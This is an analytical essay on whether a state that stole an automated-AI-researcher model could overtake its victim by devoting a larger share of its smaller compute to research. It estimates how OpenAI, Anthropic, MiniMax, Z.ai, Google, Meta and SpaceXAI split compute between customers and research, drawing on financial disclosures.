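# Customer demand and research use of AI developers' compute, and whether the difference could let a state thief overtake

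## Why might a thief with less compute do more research than its victim?

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, depend on very large stocks of specialised chips. The computing power these chips supply is called compute, and it is measured in chips, hours of chip time or money. Because chips differ considerably in speed, forecasters convert them into H100-equivalents. One unit is the processing performance of a single H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock is around 20 million H100-equivalents, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was using about 10% to 15% of the operational supply at the end of 2025.

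A developer uses part of its compute to make better models and part to run the models it already has. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) distinguishes six uses. Training runs produce the model, first by having it predict enormous amounts of text and then by rewarding it for completing tasks well. Data generation uses existing models to write training material for the next one. Research experiments are mostly smaller training runs that test an idea before the developer commits a lot of compute to it. Research automation runs models as assistants to the developer's staff. External deployment runs models for customers, and monitoring uses a cheaper model to check some of the traffic for misuse.

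Several of these uses are forms of inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. Customer inference answers requests from paying or free users outside the company. Internal inference serves the developer's own purposes, such as coding, data generation and evaluations. Research compute here means everything used to make better models: experiments, training, data generation and the internal inference that supports them. The research share is research compute divided by the developer's total compute. Dean roughly guesses that customers used about a third of OpenAI's compute in 2024.

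### What a thief gets with the weights

Training produces a file of model weights, which RAND, an American research organisation, describes as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. The weights are a very long list of numbers, and whoever copies them can run the model on other chips. Copying them spares the thief most of the cost of development, since the weights are the end product of the developer's whole investment, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026).

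Banerjee points out in a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, that weights reveal a model's architecture but little about how its developer trained it. Banerjee adds that an attacker skilled enough to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the training methods too.

Weight theft also differs from distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's outputs. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported that in September 2026 American security agencies accused China-based AI companies of distilling US models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented case of weight theft as of December 2025. The thief discussed here is therefore hypothetical, though few people who write about AI security think that stealing weights is beyond a determined state.

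How much a stolen model is worth depends on what it can do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that stealing GPT-4, then a leading model, would have done little for China without the recipe for building it. He worried most about the theft of an automated researcher, an AI system able to do most of the work of an AI research engineer or scientist. With those weights, he wrote, China could immediately automate its own AI research, even from far behind, and "any lead the US had would vanish".

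A thief who copies an ordinary model catches up with one product while the victim's staff go on to build the next, but a thief who copies an automated researcher can also use it to develop new models. A state that lacked enough first-rate AI scientists could run thousands of copies of one. How many copies it could run, and how many experiments they could carry out, would depend on its chips. Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that makes its developer's research five times faster. A thief who ran it would get the same boost, which Banerjee says would make it "dramatically easier" for a lagging country to leapfrog. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a smaller effect, in which stealing a model that speeds up research by 50% would speed up China's research by nearly as much.

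*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading companies. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* raises the possibility that the models that speed up research most may be ones customers never see, and warns that such internal models are tempting targets.

### The argument and its arithmetic

Here, the victim is the developer whose weights are stolen, and the thief is the state that copies and runs them.

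1. The victim is a business. Customers and investors pay for its chips, and in return it must keep a large part of its compute busy answering customers' requests.
2. The thief has no such obligation. It did not pay to develop the model, it has a treasury behind it, and it can put nearly all the compute it controls into research.
3. After the theft both sides have the same automated researcher. The victim's advantage in models and skilled people shrinks, and the compute that each side puts behind the research matters more.
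4. The thief may therefore have more compute for research than the victim, although its total is smaller. If more research compute means faster progress, the thief moves ahead from a roughly equal start.

Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. If so, a thief would give up little profit by not serving customers, which supports the second step.

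The comparison in the fourth step comes down to one multiplication:

research compute = total compute × research share

The thief has more research compute than the victim only if

thief's total ÷ victim's total > victim's research share ÷ thief's research share

The right-hand side is the break-even point, the smallest fraction of the victim's total compute that the thief needs to match the victim's research compute. The reciprocal of the break-even point is the allocation gap, which is the thief's research share divided by the victim's.

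Take an invented victim with 100 units of compute and a research share of 50%. It has 50 units for research. A thief with only 60 units, 90% of them in research, has 54. The break-even point is 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, and the thief's total of 0.6 is just above it. The allocation gap is 1.8, enough to make up for a total that is 40% smaller. Modest changes to any of the numbers reverse the result:

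| Case (invented figures) | Victim's research compute | Thief's research compute |
|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 100 × 50% = 50 | 60 × 90% = 54 |
| Victim raises its research share | 100 × 60% = 60 | 60 × 90% = 54 |
| Thief manages a lower research share | 100 × 50% = 50 | 60 × 75% = 45 |
| Thief has a smaller total | 100 × 50% = 50 | 50 × 90% = 45 |

A thief can also gain only so much by giving a larger share of its compute to research. No research share can exceed 100%, so the allocation gap can't be larger than 1 divided by the victim's share. The most a thief can gain is a factor of 2 against a victim that gives half its compute to research, and 1.25 against one that gives 80%. In the second case, a thief with less than four fifths of the victim's total compute will have less research compute even if it uses everything it has for research.

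### Who has made the case

No published work appears to set out this argument in full, though several contain large parts of it. Aschenbrenner included the third step, that a theft would leave both sides with equal models, and concluded that this equality might be enough for China to win. His reasons were that China might outbuild the United States, because it can put up power plants and data centres faster, and that it might proceed with less caution. That argument relies on the thief's total compute growing past the victim's, whereas the argument from research shares is meant for a thief whose total stays smaller.

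The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* warns that stolen internal models built to automate AI research could help China reach lasting technological parity with the United States, but it does not claim that China could overtake. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* comes closer to that claim, though it considers leaked knowledge rather than theft. When knowledge leaks out of the leading companies, developers with little compute don't have to find the ideas themselves, which makes it easier for them to leapfrog the frontier.

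The scenario AI 2027 comes closest to a worked example, and in it the thief does not overtake its victim. Chinese intelligence steals a model called Agent-2 from a fictional American company, OpenBrain, in February 2027. By August the Chinese state has given a single developer almost all of the country's compute, and AI 2027 describes this centralisation as China's only advantage. China has 10% of the world's compute to OpenBrain's 20%, and its project moves at half OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit".

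The break-even formula shows why pooling its compute was not enough for China. Dean, whose forecast supplied the scenario's compute figures, estimates that the leading company, OpenBrain, spends only 18% of its compute on customers in that quarter and 3% on monitoring, leaving 79% for research. OpenBrain would then have about 16% of the world's compute for research, while China could not exceed 10% even if it used every chip it had. The example is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dean calls the breakdown a best guess and because by August OpenBrain has moved on to a better model than the stolen one. But it shows how much the argument depends on the victim having many customers, since OpenBrain had already shifted most of its compute to internal work by the time the thief got started.

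Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a lead in compute compounds into a lead in AI, because more compute allows more experiments, which lead to more algorithmic improvements. It notes that compute both trains models and serves customers, but it doesn't consider what share goes to research. The conclusion follows easily if both sides divide their compute in similar proportions. If they don't, national totals overstate the lead of whichever side has more customers to serve, and the allocation gap is the size of that overstatement.

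### What has to be true

Five assumptions carry the argument, and it can fail at any of them.

The victim's research share has to be low. This is a matter of fact about a few companies, and they publish little about it.

The thief's lead also depends on the victim keeping its research share low after the theft. In the starting example, the thief leads by 4 units. The victim could erase that lead by moving 4 of the 50 units that serve its customers to research, which would cut their compute by 8%. It is less clear whether a company could do that without losing the revenue that pays for its chips.

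To do more research than its victim with less compute, a thief must devote a larger share of its compute to research, and a government's power to command does not guarantee that it will. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a commission of the US Congress, Lohn (2026) argues that American companies want the most capable system, including one that can improve itself, whereas China wants its models used as widely as possible. A state with that aim also needs compute to serve users. Lohn does not think this removes the motive for theft, and calls China's incentives mixed.

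A thief with less compute can do more research than its victim only if its total is close enough to the victim's for the difference in allocation to make up the shortfall. A state thief may be able to pool the chips of a whole country, while the victim is a single company with a modest fraction of its own country's compute. This comparison favours the thief more than the usual one between nations. But passing one company does not mean passing its American rivals, or a government that steps in. In *AI 2027*, the White House draws up plans to hand other companies' data centres to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%.

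Lastly, the thief's research compute has to produce progress fast enough. In the example, the thief has 8% more research compute than the victim, but the formula doesn't show how much faster that would make its research or how long it would need to take a clear lead. The two sides are also level only at the moment of the theft, because the victim keeps improving its model while the thief is still learning to run the stolen one.

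The comparison assumes that both sides spend the same compute and time on safety work and wait equally long between finishing a model and using it. Real thieves and victims might well differ on both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that thieves would escape the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that now encourage companies to deploy their models safely, and Aschenbrenner expected a Chinese project to skip precautions that an American one would take. Either difference would favour the thief, but neither depends on the victim having customers.

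## How do leading developers divide their compute between customers and research?

Developers rarely disclose how they allocate their compute (Denain and Wu 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Outsiders rely on leaked accounts, press reports on documents that companies showed to investors, and the prospectuses that several companies have filed to sell shares to the public. Almost all of this information is in dollars rather than chips. But OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, so a year's compute bill is a fair measure of the compute they used that year.

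### OpenAI

The most detailed figures are for 2024. In September of that year, OpenAI showed investors its accounts and projections, which The Information and The New York Times reported on. Epoch AI took its figures from those reports: $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI had spread the research cost over "multiple years" in its accounts, so it paid more than $1 billion in 2024. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion. It then combined training and research because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates the two.

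That gives $5 billion for research compute as defined here and $1.8 billion for customers, a research share of 74%. Rounding inference up to $2 billion lowers the share to 71%. The guess about the two-year spread has little effect, since the share would be 69% with no spreading and 77% with a three-year spread.

Epoch AI warns that the documents relied on projections for the last quarter of 2024. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, a report in the newsletter Where's Your Ed At on accounts that the Financial Times also verified, has since provided audited figures. They show research and development costs of $7.81 billion for 2024, more than enough to include $5 billion of compute. They also show a cost of revenue, which is what a company spends on delivering its product, of $2.65 billion. For OpenAI, much of that is inference. If all of it had paid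 for compute, the research share would have been 65%. The share in 2024 was therefore probably about 70%, and is unlikely to have been much below 65%.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill at $16.3 billion, of which about $8 billion went to research. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) also describes a roughly even split between research and inference in 2025, with a higher research share the year before. By these figures, OpenAI's spending on research compute grew by 60%, while spending on inference more than quadrupled.

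Epoch AI bases the even split on reported figures but doesn't list them in the way it did for 2024, so it is worth comparing with other evidence. The Decoder, a technology news site, relayed a report by The Information that OpenAI's inference costs had quadrupled in 2025 and that its adjusted gross margin had fallen to 33%. Gross margin is the part of revenue left after the cost of revenue. TechSpot reported revenue of about $13 billion for the year and an audited cost of revenue of $7.5 billion. Each of these yields an estimate of customer inference, and subtracting it from the $16.3 billion total leaves research:

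| Evidence for 2025 | Customer inference | Research share |
|---|---|---|
| Inference costs four times the $1.8 billion of 2024 | $7.2 billion | 56% |
| Audited cost of revenue, if all of it was compute | $7.5 billion | 54% |
| 33% adjusted gross margin on $13 billion of revenue | $8.7 billion | 47% |

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $4 billion on inference between August and December 2025, against revenue of $6 billion. This fits the 33% margin but adds no new evidence, because Epoch AI calculated it by dividing the year's inference bill in proportion to revenue.

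One item in the audited accounts suggests a larger research share. According to TechSpot, OpenAI booked $19.18 billion of research and development costs in 2025, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, then its main supplier of compute. If all of that payment bought research compute, the research share was at least 65%. But that would leave only $5.7 billion of the cloud bill for customers, well below the cost of revenue. Microsoft may also have received money for something other than chips. But if research compute cost only $8 billion, at least $2.6 billion of what OpenAI paid Microsoft under research and development bought something else. Half is a reasonable central figure for 2025, though the true share is more likely to be higher than lower.

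No published report of OpenAI's 2026 accounts appears to show how its compute was divided between customers and research. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reported third-quarter revenue of $10 billion. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, put the operating loss for the same quarter at $10.9 billion. Together these figures imply costs of about $21 billion, but they don't show how much of that was compute.

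The research share can still be estimated roughly. In testimony that Epoch AI cites, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the company's 2026 compute spending at $50 billion, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. At last year's 33% margin, $10 billion of revenue would require about $6.7 billion of inference, leaving 46% of the compute for research. At a 50% margin, close to that of 2024, research would get 60%. OpenAI's spending has been rising quickly, so its third-quarter spending may well have been above the average, which would make the research share higher. These figures give no sign of a large shift from the even split of 2025.

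OpenAI forecasts that research will again take the larger share of its compute spending. Muppidi and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030* that the company expected to spend $665 billion on running and training its models through 2030. The Decoder puts the training portion at nearly $440 billion, or 66% of the total. The forecast depends on revenue that OpenAI has yet to earn, and the company has revised it before. But it shows that OpenAI's management wasn't planning for customers to take an ever larger share of its compute.

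### Anthropic

In December 2025 The Information reported Anthropic's projections for 2025: revenue of $4.5 billion, spending of $4.1 billion on training models and a gross margin of 40%. Epoch AI treats the training figure as research compute. It infers from the margin that the other 60% of revenue, or $2.7 billion, went on delivering the service, and assumes that all of this was inference compute. Research then accounts for $4.1 billion of the $6.8 billion total, or 60%.

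Epoch AI calls its Anthropic numbers somewhat speculative, but its estimates for customers and research add up to $6.8 billion, which matches The Information's figure for Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill. The match would be more convincing if the figures came from different outlets. An error in the margin would change the research share only modestly, since a margin of 30% gives a share of 57% and a margin of 50% gives 65%. OpenAI also spent $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, but it gave a larger share to research than Anthropic did in 2025.

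On October 26, 2026, Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that American law requires before a company first sells shares to the public. It contains much better financial data, but it reports "compute and infrastructure" as a single expense, so it doesn't show how much went to customers and how much to research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense nearly quadrupled, from $2.334 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue grew fourteenfold over the same period, from $1.163 billion to $16.286 billion.

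Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports a compute expense of $5.6 billion and revenue of $11.6 billion for the second quarter. Anthropic says it wants to improve the ratio of revenue to compute, which can be calculated without dividing the compute between customers and research. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, lists a compute expense of $9.863 billion for the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives revenue for that quarter as $16.8 billion.

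One can still work out which splits are possible. Suppose, as Epoch AI does, that the cost of revenue consists entirely of inference. Then

research share = 1 − (1 − gross margin) × revenue ÷ compute

In the third quarter of 2026, for example, a gross margin of 60% would mean that Anthropic spent 40% of $16.8 billion, or $6.7 billion, on serving customers. That would leave $3.1 billion of its compute for research, or 32%. The same calculation for other periods and margins gives the following research shares, where the first quarter of 2026 is the half-year minus the second quarter:

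| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | 50% margin | 60% margin | 70% margin | 80% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.16bn | $2.33bn | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4.69bn | $3.35bn | 30% | 44% | 58% | 72% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | impossible | 17% | 38% | 59% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.8bn | $9.86bn | 15% | 32% | 49% | 66% |

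The entry for a 50% margin in the second quarter is marked impossible because serving customers would then have cost $5.8 billion, more than Anthropic's entire compute expense. If Anthropic did any research at all, the margin must have been above 52%, up considerably from 40% in 2025. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, used data on compute to estimate a margin of about 44% for the second quarter. That would imply a cost of revenue of $6.5 billion, which fits the filing only if a good part of that cost was something other than compute.

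Anthropic's gross margin probably rose and its research share probably fell. To keep that share at its 2025 level of 60%, Anthropic would have needed a gross margin of 81% in the second quarter and 77% in the third, up from 40% the year before. Margins that high are possible, since Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute has clearly jumped, and Epoch AI uses a range of 40% to 80% in its analysis of Anthropic's finances.

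The research share of Anthropic's compute is unlikely to have fallen to the bottom of the range. If Anthropic's margin was 40% throughout 2025, its research compute cost about $1.2 billion a quarter in the second half of that year. Spending at the same rate would have taken 22% of its compute in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic probably spent more than that. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan built around AI that improves AI, in which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Assuming that inference makes up the whole cost of revenue also lowers the estimates. In 2025 Anthropic paid its cloud partners about 8% of its revenue for sales made through them. If Anthropic deducts these payments before it calculates its gross margin, and they are still about 8% of revenue, the research shares for 2026 in the table rise by 11 to 17 percentage points.

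For the third quarter, margins of 60% to 80% imply that Anthropic uses between about a third and two thirds of its compute for research. That range is too wide to tell whether it now uses a larger share for research than OpenAI does.

The quarterly figures also show how much the research share can move because capacity arrives in large blocks. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's compute expense grew by 76% and its revenue by 45%, so its research share rose if its margin stayed the same. Much of the new expense came from a single deal. According to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic will pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for data centre capacity, with reduced fees in May and June. The third quarter was the first at the full price, so the deal accounts for $3.75 billion of that quarter's compute expense. A developer that has just added a large data centre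 can have a high research share until customer demand catches up, so the share a thief's victim devotes to research would depend on when the theft happened.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

Two much smaller Chinese developers have published what the American companies have not. MiniMax and Z.ai both sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their listing documents report the compute they used for research separately from the compute they used to serve customers. From these documents Epoch AI extracted the following costs, in millions of dollars:

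| | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 53 | 27 |
| Research compute | 142 | 183 |
| Customer inference | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 48 | 72 |
| All expenses | 314 | 312 |

Research accounts for 79% of MiniMax's compute and 95% of Z.ai's. For both companies, the research and customer figures come from company documents rather than from leaks or assumed margins, so these are the best-sourced shares available.

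Denain and Wu, also writing for Epoch AI, used the same documents and found that MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in the twelve months to September 2025. That is almost exactly the figure given above for nine months, and both can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing on it in the last quarter of 2024. For Z.ai they found $216 million in the twelve months to June 2025, which would leave just $33 million for the second half of 2024. Spreading the twelve-month totals evenly over the year lowers MiniMax's research share to 74% and Z.ai's to 92%, so the discrepancy hardly matters here.

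Denain and Wu add that Z.ai's figure covers only fees paid to outside compute suppliers. Z.ai also owns and leases some hardware, and its prospectus does not give the cost of the part used for research, so the true research share may be slightly higher. MiniMax, by contrast, rents all its research compute.

MiniMax and Z.ai show how a developer divides its compute before it has many paying customers. Z.ai earned 14 cents for every dollar it spent on compute, and it could put nearly all its chips into research because it had little customer demand to meet. Neither company resembles the developer that the state steals from in the argument, since OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost about 35 times as much as MiniMax's.

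### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

The other three leading American developers belong to larger companies, whose disclosures don't show how compute is divided between customers and research. Alphabet, Google's parent, has told investors that around half of its computing power for machine learning went to Google Cloud in 2025 and that just over half would do so in 2026. Google Cloud rents chips to outside companies, including Anthropic, and runs Google's Gemini models for business customers. The other half covers Google's own products and research at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. The shares used for research, customer inference and unrelated work such as choosing advertisements are unknown.

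Alphabet also reports an expense called "Alphabet-level activities", mainly shared AI research and development, which rose from $10.5 billion in 2024 to $16.76 billion in 2025. Epoch AI compares this expense with OpenAI's research and development costs and treats the comparison as weak evidence that DeepMind used about 1 million H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2025. Epoch's median estimate of DeepMind's total, including inference, is 1.58 million. Dividing the research figure by the total gives a research share of 63%, but the total could be from 1 million to 2.5 million, and the research figure is even less certain.

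An estimate by SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, would make the share much higher. It attributed about 40% of all Google's compute to DeepMind's training, which would be nearly 1.4 million H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's estimate of Google's working chips. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with Google's statement about its cloud business, because DeepMind's training and its consumer products together would leave little or nothing for Google's other internal uses. DeepMind may well devote a larger share of its compute to research than OpenAI does, but nobody outside Google can show this.

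Meta's disclosures are about how much of its compute goes to frontier AI. Most of Meta's income comes from advertising, and its recommender systems, the models that decide which posts and advertisements people see, use a large part of its chips. Early in 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would support this core business. Epoch AI guesses that Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds Meta's frontier models, had a little over half of the company's compute at the end of 2025, with a range of a third to four fifths. Epoch does not estimate how the division splits that compute between research and users. If a thief stole a model from Meta, the company could in principle turn over to research the large stock of chips that its recommender systems use.

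SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has incidentally revealed more than either through SpaceX's prospectus, which lists how much certain costs of the AI business rose in 2025. "Infrastructure and cloud computing" costs rose by $1.44 billion under research and development and by $412 million under cost of revenue, so research and development accounted for 78% of the increase. That figure is suggestive for a young developer with modest sales, but it is not research's share of compute, because it measures the growth in costs rather than their level and leaves out the $1.67 billion rise in depreciation on the chips themselves. The AI business also includes the social network X, whose ordinary web traffic adds to the cost of revenue.

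Since then SpaceX has also begun renting chips to other AI developers. By mid-2026 its two Colossus data centres near Memphis held about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic was renting around 0.3 million of them, and Google had agreed to rent about another 0.3 million from October. SpaceXAI cannot use rented-out chips for research, just as it cannot use chips that are busy serving subscribers. If all of Colossus counts as SpaceX's compute, these two contracts would leave at most about 60% of the mid-2026 stock for research, although SpaceX is still adding chips.

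### Shares compared, and which way they are moving

Five research shares are solid enough to set side by side. The last column divides each developer's revenue by its compute costs:

| Developer and period | Research compute | Customer inference | Research share | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | $0.14 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | $0.29 |
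| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8–2 billion | 71–74% | $0.54 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | $0.66 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% | $0.80 |

The research share falls at every step as revenue per dollar of compute rises. This is partly because Epoch AI calculated Anthropic's inference costs from its revenue. But the decline is also to be expected, because a company that sells the output of its chips must run more inference to increase revenue unless it earns more per unit of inference, and that leaves a smaller share of its compute for research. If this pattern holds, the victim's research share should be lowest where AI companies do best commercially. If the trend in the table continued, Anthropic's research share would be well under 50% in the third quarter of 2026, when it earned $1.70 per dollar of compute, and only higher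 margins could have prevented that.

The share of compute going to research has fallen. OpenAI's research share fell from a little over 70% to about 50% in a year, and Anthropic's seems to have fallen during 2025. If Anthropic's margin was a constant 40%, its research share was about 70% in the first half of the year, and subtracting the first half from the annual totals gives about 55% for the second half.

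The evidence that research's share of compute fell is stronger than the evidence for how far it fell. There are only two annual figures for OpenAI, and they come from different documents. The decline disappears only if one takes the lowest reasonable reading for 2024 and a high one for 2025, both about 65%. However, the audited accounts suggest a smaller decline. Research and development made up 75% of OpenAI's combined research costs and cost of revenue in 2024, and 72% in 2025. These costs include salaries and other expenses besides compute, so research's share of costs can stay high while its share of compute drops. But if research compute rose only from $5 billion to $8 billion, OpenAI's other research costs must have quadrupled, from $2.8 billion to about $11 billion. Some of that growth may have been compute. If so, research's share of compute in 2025 was above one half, and the fall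 from 2024 was smaller than Epoch AI's figures imply.

It is unclear whether the decline has continued into 2026. The rough range for OpenAI, 46% to 60%, includes last year's figure, and the company forecasts that training will take two thirds of the money through 2030. The range for Anthropic is much wider. If Anthropic's gross margin had been 80% in the third quarter, a thief that gave every chip to research would have had an allocation gap of 1.5 over it. At a margin of 50%, the gap would have been 6.7, so a state with less than a sixth of Anthropic's compute could have matched its research.

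## What do these figures miss or misclassify?

The shares above measure spending rather than compute. They match the split in usable research compute only if the developer pays the same price for an hour of chip time in research as in serving customers, keeps the chips equally busy in both uses, and is free to reassign them. The company's accounts must also classify each cost correctly, which is hard when the same model serves customers and helps the research staff.

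### From dollars to chips

Epoch AI estimates how many chips each developer has, and for OpenAI it starts from electricity. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia sold about three months earlier, since installation takes time. It divides the power among those chips and weights each type by its on-paper speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The result is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill and typical rental prices gives 1.64 million.

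Epoch's estimate for Anthropic is 1.19 million, based on an OpenAI memo to investors that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Google and Meta own most of their chips, so Epoch starts with what each company bought, subtracts the chips still awaiting installation (about 31% of Google's stock and 26% of Meta's at the end of 2025), and guesses how much of the rest goes to the company's AI laboratory.

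This method counts the chips a developer has available, without estimating how many sit idle or dividing them between research and customers. Epoch's figure of about 900,000 H100-equivalents for OpenAI's research in 2025 is half the fleet, because research accounted for half of the compute spending. Peak speed is also a rough guide to useful work. Denain and Wu assume that developers get less out of the H800, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, because it has the H100's peak speed but slower links between chips. A count in H100-equivalents would therefore overstate what a thief could do with a fleet of H800s.

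The same spending can buy different amounts of compute. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, but Epoch estimates that its chips at the end of the year came to 68% of OpenAI's. Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Google's and Amazon's chips, or that the sources may have counted different things.

Contract length explains part of the difference in price. Renting an H100 for a year cost a little over $2 an hour in 2024, and Epoch expects Anthropic paid less because it signed for several years. By August 2025, three-year contracts cost $1.30 to $1.60 an hour per H100-equivalent. Then demand picked up, and hourly prices rose about 30% in 2026. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 280,000 H100-equivalents, or $4.50 an hour for each. If Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month buys 300,000 H100-equivalents,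 it pays about $5.70 an hour for each.

Chips that expensive can make the split of spending differ considerably from the split of compute. Suppose Anthropic paid $2 an hour for the rest of its compute in the third quarter of 2026. The SpaceX chips would then account for 38% of the money but only 18% of the compute. If Anthropic had divided its spending equally between research and customers, research would have had 66% of the compute if all the SpaceX chips served customers, and 34% if they all did research. Anthropic made the deal soon after its annualised revenue had more than tripled in a single quarter, so it was probably hurrying to serve customers, in which case the dollar split understates research's share of the compute.

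### Inference on partners' machines

Microsoft, Amazon and Google sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models from their own data centres. OpenAI's compute figures probably leave out the inference that Microsoft runs, because Microsoft paid for the chips and OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue before 2026. Epoch AI thinks counting this inference would add around 25% to OpenAI's compute, and 50% at most. Research's share of OpenAI's 2025 compute would then fall from 50% to 40%, or to 33% with the 50% increase.

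Anthropic's research share of 60% for 2025 counts the chips behind its partners' products as customer compute, because Anthropic pays for those chips and books all the revenue. Epoch AI estimates that they make up roughly 10% of Anthropic's total compute, and warns that a developer may not control such chips and so may be unable to move them to research. Leaving them out raises Anthropic's research share to 67%. The adjustment may be larger for 2026. Early that year, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic's annualised revenue would be about a quarter lower under OpenAI's accounting rules, which suggests that partners were handling a growing part of Anthropic's sales.

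Counting a partner's chips doesn't change how much research either company does. It raises the total and lowers the research share in proportion, so the product of the two stays the same. Multiplying a total that includes partners' chips by a share that excludes them would overstate research compute. Who controls the chips does affect how far a victim could respond to a theft, since OpenAI can't order Microsoft to stop using its chips to serve Microsoft's customers.

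### Free users

Most ChatGPT users pay nothing. A company can book the cost of serving them as part of delivering its product or as the cost of winning new subscribers. PitchBook estimates that OpenAI spends about $2.9 billion on inference for 910 million non-paying users. It treats this cost as already included in OpenAI's 33% gross margin, but no public disclosure confirms that.

OpenAI's audited accounts don't quite fit that 33% margin. They show a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion on revenue of about $13 billion, which gives a gross margin of 42%. A 33% margin would require costs about $1.2 billion higher. Sacra, an investment research firm, puts OpenAI's inference costs for 2025 at $8.4 billion, also more than the whole audited cost of revenue. If these figures are right, OpenAI booked roughly $1 billion of inference under some other heading.

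OpenAI may have recorded some of its spending on inference as sales and marketing. *OpenAI, adding it up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists $527 million that OpenAI paid Microsoft under that heading in 2025. Ed Zitron, who writes Where's Your Ed At, suspects that the heading includes much more inference than that. According to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, he finds it implausible that OpenAI spent $5.73 billion on selling its products, more than Coca-Cola's marketing budget, and thinks that inference probably makes up part of it. But less than a tenth of the $5.73 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's main supplier of compute, so any inference beyond the $527 million must have come from other suppliers.

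Calculating the research share from the cost of revenue overstates it when some inference is booked as marketing. Using Sacra's figure of $8.4 billion instead of the audited $7.5 billion lowers OpenAI's research share for 2025 from 54% to 48%. If the entire sales and marketing budget had also been inference, only 19% of the cloud bill would have been left for research. That is hard to believe, because OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion under research and development.

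OpenAI paid Microsoft for more than compute. Quartz (2026) reports another $6.047 billion under cost of revenue and a total of $17.2 billion, which is more than OpenAI's entire cloud bill for the year.

### Chips that are paid for but not busy

Even a chip that is running a job uses only part of its peak speed. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards. Their appendix gives a lower range for reinforcement learning, 1% to 10%. Experiments also lose time when jobs fail, staff look for bugs, or chips wait for the next run. Final training runs keep the hardware busier, but Denain and Wu estimate that these runs accounted for only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, 12% of Z.ai's and 23% of MiniMax's.

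Research therefore does less arithmetic per dollar than it would if every job ran as efficiently as a final training run. It is unclear whether this lowers research's share of the total arithmetic, because inference for customers also uses chips inefficiently. The effect largely cancels out in a comparison between a victim and a thief, because the thief's experiments would also fail and wait. Chip-hours are the fairer measure unless one side uses its chips much more efficiently than the other.

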